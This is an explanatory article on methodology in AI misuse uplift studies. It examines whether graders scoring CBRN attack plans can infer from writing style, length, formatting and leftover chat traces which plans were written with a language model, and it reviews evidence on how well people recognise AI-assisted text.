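# How AI-Assisted Writing Reveals the Study Arm to Graders in Misuse Uplift Studies

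## What grader blinding means and how uplift studies use it

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI model changes what people can do, compared with people who lack that access. Researchers have run such studies on programming, medicine, legal work and education. A misuse uplift study applies the method to dangerous tasks. It tests, for example, whether a language model would help someone without specialist training plan an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call "uplift study" a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement from access.

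Most uplift studies are randomized controlled trials, in which researchers randomly assign participants to groups called arms. Misuse studies usually have two arms. The model arm can use a language model and often the internet, while the control arm can use only the internet. Random assignment should make the arms similar in talent, motivation and prior knowledge, apart from chance differences, so researchers attribute a difference in results to the model.

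When participants produce a written plan, graders score it. The graders usually have a doctorate or long professional experience in the domain, and they work from a rubric that lists the qualities to judge and the scale for each. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran a large study for Amazon, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Technical experts rated the accuracy and completeness of each part of a plan on 11-point scales and estimated, from 0 to 100%, how likely that part was to succeed.

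These scores can affect safety decisions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report that the uplift Anthropic measured in its own trials contributed to its decision to give Claude Opus 4 a stricter safety level. If graders can tell which plans were written with a model's help, and score them higher or lower for that reason, the measured uplift partly reflects the grading rather than what the model enabled.

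### Concealing the assignment, blinding participants, blinding graders

The word "blind" often covers several distinct precautions. Allocation concealment keeps whoever enrols participants from knowing which arm the next person will join, since they could otherwise steer abler candidates into one arm, perhaps without noticing. Participant blinding hides the arm from participants, and grader blinding keeps graders from knowing which arm a submission came from. A grader who learns or correctly suspects the arm is unblinded, and the text of a written submission may be enough to reveal it.

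Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had to deal with all of these in one trial. The research organisation Active Site ran it in the summer of 2025. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked on laboratory tasks, 77 of them with language models and 76 with the internet only. An independent statistician drew the assignment from a public source of random numbers and loaded it into a database that hid the arms from the staff. The investigators, the analysts and nearly all the staff did not know who was in which arm. The two coordinators who did know collected the participants' samples and had no part in design, assessment or analysis. According to the paper, blinding the participants was infeasible.

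Blinding participants is infeasible in all uplift studies. A drug trial can give its control arm a pill that looks like the drug, but participants in an uplift study know whether they have a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues, whose study came from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, write that "no placebo for LLM treatment exists". They list as a limitation that participants who know they have a model may perform differently because of what they expect from it.

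Practitioners describe the same limit. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, six of those studies in biology. The interviewees said that participants often cannot be blinded because work with a model is explicit and conversational, and they discussed blinding outcome assessors or analysts as a partial remedy. Paskov and colleagues conclude that such measures "do not fully resolve these dynamics". For example, blinding the grader does not keep a control participant who feels short-changed from giving up.

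They also raise the possibility that participants' expectations are part of the effect. A real malicious user would know that a model was helping, and any resulting confidence or carelessness would be part of the model's effect. This argument does not apply to graders' expectations. Nobody outside the study scores the plan, so any change in the score caused by the grader's belief about the arm is measurement error. Paskov and colleagues list nine methodological challenges for uplift studies, but they do not include graders recognising the arm from the writing.

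### Removing the label and hiding the arm

When researchers report that they blinded their graders, they usually mean that they gave the graders each submission under a code, without the participant's name or study arm.

For some objects, hiding who submitted them, when, and from where is enough to blind graders. Hong and colleagues gave every participant a random code for handing in samples, and staff mixed samples from both arms into batches before assessment so that arrival time would not reveal the arm. The two arms worked in separate spaces, so couriers carried the samples to keep graders from learning where they came from. Little else could reveal the arm, because a tube of cells contains no AI-written text.

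A written plan may contain many cues to the participant's study arm. A model has often drafted part of the text the grader reads, and any feature more common in one arm than in the other, such as length, layout or phrasing, can serve as a cue. Zhang and colleagues found, for instance, that answers from participants with models were longer and had more step-by-step lists. Labeling answers with code numbers does not remove these differences.

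Reports of uplift studies tend not to distinguish between graders not being told the study arm and graders not knowing it. The study team can vouch that the graders were not told, but only evidence from the graders, such as their guesses about which arm each plan came from, can support the claim that they did not know.

### Outcomes that a grader's belief can and cannot move

How much damage an unblinded grader can do depends on how much judgement the scoring requires.

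Zhang and colleagues compared 57 novices with and without models on eight sets of biology tasks. Five of the sets are multiple choice and scored with an answer key. On one of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, novices with models scored 0.277 on average and novices without them scored 0.051. On another, which covers human pathogens, the scores were 0.413 and 0.104. Knowing each participant's arm would not have changed a grader's marks on these tests, so graders' beliefs did not contribute to these gaps, which are among the largest in the literature.

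Of the other three sets, one has short written responses and two are longer and involve coding. The main text does not describe who scored the short responses or whether those scorers knew the arm, and it reports no test of blinding. The authors analysed what participants wrote using "condition-blind" annotators, which were language models that received the text without the condition label. The same analysis led the authors to conclude that responses in the model arm often contained model-generated text, so the text itself may well have revealed the arm to the annotators.

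In the Active Site trial, most of the results came from a plate reader, an automated cell counter and a sequencing service, and fixed thresholds determined whether they counted as success or failure. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference on their main outcome: 5.2% of the model arm and 6.6% of the control arm completed the core sequence of tasks (P = 0.759).

Blinding was still useful in that trial for peripheral decisions that required judgment. After the study ended, the team lowered the success threshold for one task fivefold, reasoning that the original figure did not reflect the small quantities of material participants had received. Knowing which arm would gain could have influenced that decision, but the team made it before unblinding. A three-person committee, also blinded, used attendance logs and completion times to decide who had participated fully enough to count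 in a secondary analysis. The trial's methods section describes no test of whether staff had guessed the arms, but this matters little given how the outcomes were determined.

Graders have no answer key or instrument for scoring an attack plan. Gupta and colleagues point out that no one can carry out the plans to see whether they work, so expert assessments are "necessarily projective rather than empirically grounded". If an expert puts the chance of success at 30% rather than 20%, no measurement contradicts them. Of all the outcomes in uplift research, these scores leave the most room for a grader's beliefs to affect the result, and several of the best-known misuse studies depend on them.

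### What graders saw in the studies that score plans

The first controlled studies of this type appeared in 2024. The research institute RAND randomly assigned 15 small groups playing the attacker to work with the internet alone or with the internet and a language model. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two arms (p = 0.64). OpenAI's January 2024 study of 50 experts and 50 students found at most a mild uplift, which lost statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In 2025, Anthropic described a trial on acquiring biological weapons in the system card for its Claude 4 models, a published report on their testing. The trial had 8 to 10 people per condition and reported its results as ratios between the arms, 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.

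These figures come from Gupta and colleagues' comparison of earlier studies with their own, which covers domain, sample, design, statistics and findings. It mentions blinding only in the entry for the Amazon study, and it doesn't report any check that graders remained blind in the OpenAI, RAND or Anthropic studies. Those graders may still have been blind, and their blinding may have been checked. The comparison is also not wholly reliable on design, because it lists the OpenAI study as a randomized trial, while the paper's discussion of related work groups that study with assessments that lacked control groups.

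Whether graders could recognise the study arm would matter most in Anthropic's trial, because of the decision it informed and because it had so few people per condition. If graders recognised the arm behind a handful of plans and scored them accordingly, the ratio could shift noticeably. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting evaluations, uses this trial as its example of a test that can yield valuable information but may be less valuable if outsiders cannot scrutinise the method. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained more generally that it is often hard to tell from a model card what an uplift study actually did.

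Amazon's study is much larger, and Gupta and colleagues describe its grading in far more detail. It covered all four CBRN domains and had three groups. A crossover group planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. A control-only group planned without the model on the first day and then stopped, and a treatment-only group planned with the model from the start. Participants without the model had a conventional search engine. This design lets the researchers estimate both what the model adds when a person plans from scratch and what it adds to an existing plan. Gupta and colleagues report 527 participants, although the group sizes in their results table add up to 531.

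Two technical experts and two operational experts, who specialize in how violent groups work, scored each plan independently. If two scores differed by three or more points on an 11-point scale, or by 30 or more percentage points on an estimate of likelihood, a further expert joined as adjudicator. Gupta and colleagues then averaged the four to six ratings for each plan. The size of the panel is unclear. They give a figure of 67 experts in the conclusion, but list 46 technical and 32 operational experts, 78 in total, in the section on recruitment. They write that the technical experts for the radiological and nuclear domains "largely coincided". If the same eleven people covered both domains, the total would be 67, but the paper does not explain the difference.

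The authors state that none of the experts knew whether a plan had been made with or without the model, and an appendix describes the procedure. Participants saw a sample plan that set the expected level of detail, then entered their own plans in a structured form, writing in the first person and the future tense. At the end of each session a facilitator checked the plan and removed slips such as "the LLM told me", and a second quality check followed before the plan went to the experts. These steps hide more than labelling the plans with code numbers would. The common form and narrative voice probably also reduced some differences in layout, although the authors present them as quality control, not blinding. The participant's or the model's vocabulary, sentence structure, fluency and amount of text in each field were left unchanged.

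Neither the paper nor its appendices report any test of whether the blinding held. Several features of the design make one desirable.

The first is the number of plans each expert reads. The group sizes imply about 700 plans, half of them model-assisted, and at least 2,800 ratings. If the ratings are spread evenly, each expert reads between 30 and 45 plans. A person who reads that many plans for the same scenario, about half of them from one source, has a good chance of noticing that they fall into two kinds.

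The crossover group gives graders another way to learn the arm. Every second-day plan is a revision made with the model, so an expert who saw both versions of a plan, or recognised one as a revision, would know the arm for certain. Gupta and colleagues do not describe how they distributed plans among experts, and ensuring that no expert saw both versions would have removed most of this risk. Experts also rated the model-assisted plans, and only those, on a four-point scale of expert-level quality. If the same experts did this before finishing the blinded scoring, they would have seen plans they knew were model-assisted while they still had others to score blind. Gupta and colleagues also do not give the order of the two tasks.

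The technical experts were told not to mark a plan down for using bare bullet points, provided that it covered the necessary steps and they were fairly sure the writer could have supplied more detail with more time. The stated reason was that participants worked under time pressure. This rule should reduce the advantage of long, polished text, whatever a grader believes about its origin. But it also requires the grader to estimate what the writer knew beyond what the page shows, and a suspicion that a chatbot wrote the page could easily affect that estimate.

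The adjudication rule also does little to protect against unblinding, because a third expert sees a plan only when the first two disagree. If both experts recognise a plan as model-assisted and this biases them in the same direction, they will agree, so the rule won't apply.

The appendix calls the evaluation "double-blind", which in medicine normally means that neither the participants nor the assessors know which arm a participant is in. The participants knew whether they had a model, though they saw it only under the alias FarSite, so the label can apply at most to the expert scoring. The body of the paper uses the more precise term "group-blind".

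### What the reporting guidelines require

Hong and colleagues followed the 2025 version of CONSORT, the checklist that medical researchers use to report randomized trials. Guidance for AI evaluation is newer and contains less about graders.

The STREAM standard of McCaslin and colleagues has 28 reporting criteria in six categories, which outside reviewers can use to score a developer's report. For evaluations with human graders, the summary checklist has items on who the graders were, how they graded and how closely they agreed. It has no separate item on whether the graders knew the source of an answer or whether anyone checked this, though a developer could mention blinding under the grading process. Agreement between graders cannot replace such a check, for the same reason that Amazon's adjudication rule cannot. The gap exists partly because McCaslin and colleagues wrote version 1 for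 benchmarks, tests in which the model itself answers fixed questions. They state that it is not sufficient for uplift studies and offer preliminary guidance on those in an appendix.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper, addresses uplift studies directly. It sets out five principles and 33 guidelines, meant as a design aid, a rubric for reviewers and a starting point for formal standards. One principle is internal validity, which concerns whether the model caused the difference between the arms. Under that heading, the main text lists threats such as control participants who secretly use a model, spillovers between participants, models that change during the study and uneven compliance with instructions, but it does not mention graders who work out which arm a participant was in.

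The paper comes closest to the problem in its discussion of construct validity, which concerns whether a score captures the ability it is supposed to measure. It warns that AI can raise scores "through superficial fluency or verbosity". This is a risk in any study in which experts score prose, and grader blinding does not prevent it, because a grader can reward fluent writing without considering which arm it came from.

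## Which features of a text reveal language model help

A cue is any feature more common in one arm than in the other, so the same feature can be a cue in one study and not in another. Bullet points don't reveal the arm if the submission form makes everybody use them, but if mostly participants with a chatbot submit bulleted plans, a grader can start to treat bullets as a sign of chatbot use. A cue also rarely shows for certain which arm a single text came from, because some control participants write long, tidy answers and some participants with a model write short, careless ones.

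Much of the evidence on which features reveal language model help comes from essays, news stories, peer reviews and scientific papers, where researchers can collect thousands of texts of known origin. Researchers have published far less about how participants in misuse uplift studies wrote.

### What Scale AI and SecureBio measured

Zhang and colleagues compared participants' free text in the two arms, using statistical models that allowed for differences between participants and between questions. Each difference below is the model arm's value minus the control arm's.

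| Feature of the response | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +37.8 words | 23.8 to 51.0 |
| Step-by-step lists | +22.3 percentage points of responses | 18.5 to 26.0 |
| Connectives such as "therefore" | +0.8 percentage points of all words | 0.2 to 1.3 |
| Sources listed | +0.38 per response | 0.27 to 0.50 |
| Specialist terms | −0.5 percentage points of all words | −0.8 to −0.1 |
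| Clarity score | −0.09 standard deviations | −0.15 to −0.02 |

The main text reports the list figure, 0.223, as a share of responses, but the full results label it a count. If it is a count, it means roughly one extra list for every four or five responses.

This text was mostly short notes and reflections on the biology tasks, and none of it was an attack plan. Responses averaged about 41 words in the control arm and 92 in the model arm. Both arms answered the same opening questions about where they had got stuck and what they had learned. The model arm then answered four more about the chatbots, and the control arm answered three about working without them. Some of the model arm's extra length may therefore come from having more to report, so word count is weaker evidence of model-generated text than the step-by-step lists are.

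The sample notes in the paper's appendix also show why these figures don't transfer directly to plans. One participant in the model arm describes a contradiction between Claude and Gemini, and one in the control arm writes that LLMs "would have been hugely helpful here". The content of such notes reveals the arm, whatever their style. A plan is longer and follows a set structure, and the writer usually has no reason to mention the chatbot, so style would matter more and the size of each difference could be quite unlike the figures above.

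### Length and formatting

Peer reviews of scientific papers show the same difference in length. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that human reviews averaged 155 words, while the averages for 12 language models ranged from 194 to 516.

Length still depends on the model and the request. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, asked several models to write a research paper of about 6,400 words from a real title and abstract. Given 2019 abstracts, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote about 1,470 words on average, while the newer GPT-5.6-sol wrote about 8,450. A grader who learned in 2024 that chatbots fall short of the requested length would now be misled by the newer model's papers.

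Zamaraeva and colleagues trace the taste for length and layout to training. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, have a person or another model mark the better one, and train the model towards the preferred answers. Earlier work that they cite found that raters favour longer answers, and that both raters and the automated scorers trained on their choices favour lists, bold text and links. (Whether expert graders share these tastes is a separate matter from whether they can recognise them.)

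In a misuse study, a form with fixed fields like Amazon's removes most layout cues but does little to even out length, since a participant with a chatbot can fill every field in the time a control participant needs to type a few sentences. A strict word limit per field would make length less revealing but would also cut detail that graders may need.

### Vocabulary, connectives and grammar

The best-known evidence on vocabulary comes from *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024). Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues tracked word frequencies in 14 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 to find words that had become more common than earlier years would predict, much as epidemiologists estimate excess deaths. Certain style words rose abruptly after chatbots appeared. From the size of the excess, Kobak and colleagues estimate that language models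 had processed at least 10% of the 2024 abstracts. The method measures use across the whole literature but cannot identify any single abstract as model-assisted, and most vocabulary cues in an uplift study have the same limit.

Language models also differ from people in grammar. In *Do LLMs Write Like Humans?*, Reinhart and colleagues gave six models the first 500 words of human texts, had them write the next 500, and counted 66 linguistic features. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), models trained to follow instructions used present participial clauses, such as "allowing the team to continue", two to five times as often as people. They used nominalizations, nouns made from verbs or adjectives ("utilization" for "use"), 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o and its smaller version used a few words, including "camaraderie" and "palpable", more than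 100 times as often. A classifier using such features picked the right source from six models and a human 66% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing.

Stock phrases also reveal language model help. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counted the phrase "one of the most" 2,787 times in model text and 870 times in the large collection of human text used for comparison.

Some features suggest AI use in one genre or model and human writing in another, so a general list of "signs of AI" can mislead a grader. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Participants who had a model generate much of the text used about half as many pronouns as the control group, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human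 and LLM-Generated News Text*, which studied older models, found that the models used more pronouns than human journalists and fewer nouns and adjectives. Reporters already write impersonally, so a model's impersonal style stands out less in news than in personal opinion essays.

Model generations differ in the same way. In *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays*, the human essays scored 95.7 for lexical diversity, the variety of words in a text, while ChatGPT-3 essays scored 75.7 and ChatGPT-4 essays scored 108.9. Low diversity would therefore have pointed to the model when the comparison was with ChatGPT-3, but to the human when it was with ChatGPT-4. The ChatGPT-4 essays also had fewer discourse markers than the human ones (0.36 against 0.57), whereas participants with models in the Scale AI and SecureBio study used more connectives, though the two measures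 may not cover the same words.

### Whether newer models keep the same habits

The phrase "rather than" is a good test of whether the cues from 2023 and 2024 still hold. Zamaraeva and colleagues compared papers on language technology from 2019 and 2026 and found that use of the phrase rose from 0.13 to 0.99 times per 1,000 words. They then had models write papers from the titles and abstracts of 200 of the 2019 papers. The original papers used the phrase 0.11 times per 1,000 words and GPT-4o used it 0.08 times, so it was not a cue in 2024. GPT-5.6-sol used it 1.62 times and GPT-6-sol 1.98 times, and both used it in every paper. Three Claude models used it in nearly every paper, at lower rates than the two newer GPT models. Tülu 3, an openly available model, used it no more often than the human authors did.

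Some older cues are fading. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite work by Geng and Trotta, who found that in scientific preprints some words associated with early ChatGPT later became less common while others kept rising. One explanation is that authors learned to edit out the words that declined.

Removing a phrase may also lead a model to use a similar one more often. When GPT-6-sol revised its own papers after a critical review, "rather than" fell from 1.98 to 1.84 uses per 1,000 words, while the related pattern "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77. Instructions in the prompt seem to help only a little. In *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025), prompting marginally reduced some of the differences from human writing.

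Newer models still have recognisable writing habits, but these differ from those of older models, so a grader's or researcher's list of cues goes out of date as models change. To find out which cues reveal model help in an uplift study, researchers have to measure them in that study's own submissions.

### Polish

Polish here means correct grammar, smooth sentences and an even, professional tone. In the ChatGPT essay comparison, raters gave the human essays an average of 3.90 for language mastery and the ChatGPT-4 essays 5.25, a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations. The size of the gap depends heavily on who is in the control arm, because students writing under time pressure leave errors that a model would not, while a professional writer might leave none.

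Polished text can still be unclear. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, responses from the model arm scored slightly lower for clarity. Among the peer reviews, the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs, was 13.1 for humans and 25.4 for Llama 3.3, whose sentences were unusually long. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to the human reviewers, at 13.7, but it also wrote the longest reviews of any model, so a text can resemble human writing on one cue and differ on another.

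A text can acquire this polish even when the model only edits it. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models edit 86 student essays from 2021, before chatbots were widely available. Even when instructed to make only minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56% and raised adjectives by 40 to 87%. When the students revised their own essays, the use of any part of speech typically changed by less than 5%. A participant who works out a plan alone and then asks the chatbot to tidy the English may hand in a text that looks like the model's work.

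### Leftover traces of the chat

Participants sometimes paste more than they meant to. A submission may open with a phrase such as "Certainly, here is a revised version", close with an offer to expand on any point, or contain the asterisks that a chat window would have turned into bold type. It may also include a stock caveat, such as a reminder to consult a professional, which makes little sense in a plan written in the voice of an attacker. Unlike vocabulary or grammar, one of these traces can be close to conclusive on its own, because hardly any control participant would write it.

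Invented references are another sign of language model help. Models can cite papers that do not exist, and people seldom do this by accident, but a grader will notice only by looking the references up. Whether a text has references at all is a weaker sign and does not point consistently to either arm. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that models are less likely than scientists to supply references and often delete them when asked to improve a human text, whereas in the Scale AI and SecureBio study the model arm listed more sources.

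Quality checks such as Amazon's, in which facilitators deleted mentions of the model, remove the obvious traces. Caveats and false citations are harder to remove because they may be part of the plan's claims, and deleting them would change what graders are supposed to score.

### How informative a cue is

Some of these features differ between the arms by a lot and others barely, so it helps to put them on one scale. Suppose a feature, such as length, follows a bell curve with the same spread in both arms, and the average in the model arm is higher by d standard deviations. Pick one text at random from each arm and subtract the control value from the model value. The result has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of the two texts add up. The probability that the model-arm text has the higher value is therefore

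Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With d = 0, the probability is one half and the feature is not a cue. With d = 0.5, it is 0.64.

If a reader combines cues that are independent within each arm and weights them optimally, the combined separation D is the square root of the sum of the squared separations. Three cues of 0.5 each give D = √0.75 = 0.87, and the reader then has a 0.73 probability of picking the assisted text from a pair with one text from each arm. Real cues overlap, because a text with many lists is often also long and full of connectives. If every pair of the three cues has a correlation of 0.5, the combined separation is only 0.61 and the probability 0.67.

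Graders, however, usually see one plan at a time, without a matching plan from the other arm. If half the plans come from each arm, the best possible hit rate on single plans is Φ(D/2), which is lower than for matched pairs.

| Cue or cues | Separation in standard deviations | Chance that the model-arm text of a random pair has more of the feature | Best possible hit rate on single texts |
|---|---|---|---|
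| Clarity in Zhang and colleagues (reversed) | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| One cue of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Three cues of 0.5, each pair correlated at 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Three independent cues of 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Nominalizations, ChatGPT-4 against human essays | 1.34 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The last row uses the means and standard deviations from the 2023 essay comparison, 1.73 (0.49) for ChatGPT-4 and 1.06 (0.51) for the human essays. The clarity difference in the Scale AI and SecureBio study is statistically significant but gives a grader almost no help in identifying the study arm. The 38 extra words may help a good deal, but the published tables give no standard deviation for length, so we cannot calculate d. Future uplift studies could easily report that standard deviation.

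Statisticians often report the same probability as the AUC (area under the curve) of a classifier. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, a model that combined many linguistic features separated original scientific texts from LLM-modified ones with an AUC of 0.65. This corresponds to a D of about 0.54, hardly more than that of a single cue with a D of 0.5. The difference in nominalizations was much larger, probably in part because ChatGPT wrote those essays from scratch. Participants in uplift studies fall somewhere between these two cases, depending on how much they let the model write.

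One weakness of the formula is that it assumes human and model texts vary equally, when models often vary less than people. ChatGPT-3's lexical diversity had a standard deviation of 12.9, against 23.5 for the human essays. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) counts such uniformity as a difference in itself, and scales a model's departure from human style by how much two successive passages of human text differ. A grader who reads dozens of plans can infer a common source from their uniformity, even if no single plan is odd. The evidence on whether model help makes texts more alike is mixed. The heavily AI-written essays in the trial by Abdulhai and colleagues formed a tight cluster. Zhang and colleagues found model-arm responses slightly less alike than control responses in their adjusted estimate, but more alike in their raw averages.

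The formula also understates how much rare traces reveal. If 5% of model-arm plans contain a pasted chat phrase and no control plans do, the chance that a random model-arm plan ranks above a random control plan on this feature is only 52.5%, counting each tie as half. But a grader who sees the phrase is almost certain which arm the plan came from.

### Participants who do not write the way their arm suggests

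A cue is defined in terms of study arms, but the marks on a text come from how someone wrote it, which may not match their arm.

Many people with access to a model barely use it for writing. Of the 55 participants who had a model in the essay trial, 28 generated less than 40% of their text with it, and 12 refused to generate the essay with it at all. These light users' essays were spread out much like the control essays. Similarly, *Human vs. LLM Creativity* reports, for one group of texts, a lexical diversity of 97 for human authors, 99 for people with AI assistance and 191 for the model alone. Light users may still leave cues in the content. In the essay trial, they cited expert opinions, which participants without a model rarely did.

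If a control participant secretly uses a chatbot, a grader who correctly recognises the text as a model's work will assign it to the wrong arm. Zhang and colleagues logged model use on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere, although they note that most participants on the written tasks were hourly staff with little reason to cheat. Control participants may also come to write more like a model without cheating. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research in which people had begun to adopt model-like patterns in their speech.

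These two kinds of mismatch weaken the cues by an amount that is easy to calculate. Let p be the probability from the formula when every participant in the model arm submits model-written text and nobody in the control arm does. If a share a of the model arm and a share c of the control arm actually submit such text, the probability becomes

0.5 + (a − c)(p − 0.5).

If a grader can tell whether a text was AI-assisted 73% of the time, and half of the model arm and a tenth of the control arm wrote with a model's help, the grader's accuracy at guessing the study arm falls to 59%. That accuracy is uneven across plans, because half the model-arm plans look like a chatbot's work and the other half are indistinguishable from control plans. The grader would then identify the arm mainly for the heaviest users, who may also be the participants the model helped most.

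Control text copied from websites is harder to classify. Professional web prose, like model text, is fluent, impersonal and full of nouns, so it can lead a grader to wrongly suspect a chatbot. The news comparison suggests that a shortage of pronouns would not help tell the two apart. Copied passages may be recognizable in other ways, such as a sudden change of tone between paragraphs. If such changes are more common in the control arm, graders could also use them to identify that arm.

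Good content can also reveal the study arm. If the model helps people plan, accurate and complete steps will be more common in the model arm, and an expert could reasonably guess the arm from them. Removing this cue would also remove the effect the study is trying to measure. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, however, the model arm used slightly fewer specialist terms, which are a crude sign of expertise.

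### Leaks outside the writing

The order, numbering and contents of the files given to graders can reveal the study arm. For example, study staff might export all the model-arm files first or number participants by arm. Extra files can also reveal it. Zhang and colleagues required participants with models to upload their reports from Gemini Deep Research, a tool that writes long research summaries, and participants used it on 37.5% of model-arm tasks. The researchers collected these reports for their own records. If a study gave graders a participant's whole folder, the presence of such a report would identify the arm.

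Dates can also reveal model help. In the Amazon study, participants made all their second-day plans with the model. Based on the group sizes that Gupta and colleagues report, a visible date would identify 178 of the 353 model-assisted plans.

A revised plan can also contain traces of its earlier draft. The participant's sentences may appear beside passages in a different voice, numbering may skip where the model inserted a step, and a phrase such as "in the updated version" may refer to something the grader has not seen. Tracked changes or a document's revision history would show the whole revision process. Staff can prevent most of this by exporting plain text, deleting dates and shuffling the files before the graders receive them, but the plan will still change voice.

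## How well readers recognise AI-assisted text

A cue unblinds a grader only if the grader notices it and links it to the right arm. Software can exploit cues that readers miss. In *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026), a simple classifier used the rates of grammatical features to identify whether statistics reports came from students writing before language models were widespread, from language models, or from experts. It classified 99.46% of the test texts correctly and mistook no student report for a model's. Human readers' accuracy has ranged from worse than chance to nearly as high as that classifier's, depending on the readers and the texts.

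### Ordinary readers and their rules of thumb

In experiments that predate ChatGPT, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, showed 4,600 people self-descriptions of the kind used in job applications, dating profiles and home-sharing listings, and asked which ones a language model had written. In the three main experiments, people were right 50 to 52% of the time. Accuracy was similar when people were paid for correct answers (51.6%) or given immediate feedback (51.2%).

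Yet the texts contained usable cues. A separate group of 1,300 crowdworkers marked texts as nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, without judging the source. They called 12.7% of the AI texts and 7.1% of the human texts repetitive. A rule that labelled a text as AI whenever at least one in three raters found it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for people who judged the source directly.

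Readers lost the advantage that valid cues gave them by also relying on mistaken ones. They took grammatical errors, long words and rare word pairs as signs of AI, although all three were more common in the human texts. They also took first-person pronouns and family topics as signs of a human author, although neither reliably indicated the source. When Jakesch and colleagues selected AI texts that fitted these beliefs, readers judged 65.7% of them human, compared with 51.7% of the human-written texts. A grader can therefore suspect AI assistance because of features unrelated to the study arm.

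### Readers who write with language models

Some readers who often use models for writing do far better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine freelancers to read non-fiction articles of fewer than 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and models wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. Four of the freelancers rarely or never used a model for writing. They recognised 56.7% of the AI articles but also flagged 51.7% of the human ones as AI, which is close to guessing. Yet they rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5. The other five often used models for editing, copywriting and similar work. Without training or feedback, they recognised 92.7% of the AI articles and flagged 4.0% of the human ones.

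The five then read four more batches of 60 articles, including some that a model had paraphrased and some that OpenAI's o1-Pro had written with instructions to avoid the clues these readers relied on. Their majority vote was wrong on one article out of 300. To be right about 94% of the time on single texts, a reader needs a combined separation of roughly 3.2 standard deviations, more than twice that of the nominalizations in the 2023 essay comparison. The five reached that level by combining many cues. They mentioned vocabulary in 53.1% of their explanations and sentence structure in 35.9%, but one reader also noticed how often the models named people Emily or Sarah, and another looked for unnatural-sounding quotations.

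The majority vote hides large differences between individual readers. One of the five recognised only 16.7% of the o1-Pro articles, and none of those written to evade detection, because this reader took contractions and slang as proof of a human author. Another, who knew the words ChatGPT overuses but not the ones Claude does, recognised 80% of the Claude articles but also flagged 30% of the human articles in the same batch as AI-written. Individual rates matter more than the vote for uplift studies, because each grader scores alone and is influenced by their own guess about whether the writer used AI.

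Russell and colleagues selected these five readers by finding one outstanding reader in a first group of five and then recruiting four more with a similar background. Their result shows how well experienced users can recognise wholly generated articles, but not how many graders in a biology or chemistry study could do the same.

### Specialists judging texts in their own field

Tests on subject specialists have mostly found poor recognition, and in some the specialists did worse than guessing.

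Zeinali, O'Neil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans*, asked 21 specialists, mostly librarians and research support staff, to score three plans for how applicants for US health research grants will store and share their data. One was a real sample plan, one was written by Llama 3.3 and one by GPT-4.1. The specialists also said whether a person or a model had written each plan. Fourteen correctly identified the human plan and 15 the Llama plan, but only three correctly identified the GPT plan.

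In total, the judges gave 32 correct answers out of 63, which looks like guessing, but the total combines two opposite results. Seven judges attributed the human plan to a model, more than twice as many as attributed the GPT plan to a model. The judges also liked the GPT plans best and the Llama plans least, so they may have reasoned that a good plan must have been written by a person. The counts fit that explanation but can't confirm it.

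*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) reports a similar reversal. Five physicians read paired discussions of 31 medical cases, one by a doctor writing for the *New England Journal of Medicine* and one by an AI system called CaBot. They identified the source correctly for 16 of the 62 texts, or 26%. Even if only 31 of those judgments were independent because of the pairing, guessing would produce a result this low about once in 200 attempts. The physicians evidently saw a difference between the texts but tended to mistake which was which. One noted "human speech patterns" in CaBot's text and "AI speech patterns" in the doctor's.

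Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence without consensus?*, kept the subject matter constant by comparing human and AI abstracts of the same 15 published urology studies. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a new abstract from the text of every paper. Eight urologists, seven of them still in training, judged all 60 abstracts, including the originals. They recognised 49.3% of the AI abstracts and 62.4% of the human ones. Their confidence did not predict whether they were right, and they agreed with one another about individual abstracts no more than expected by chance.

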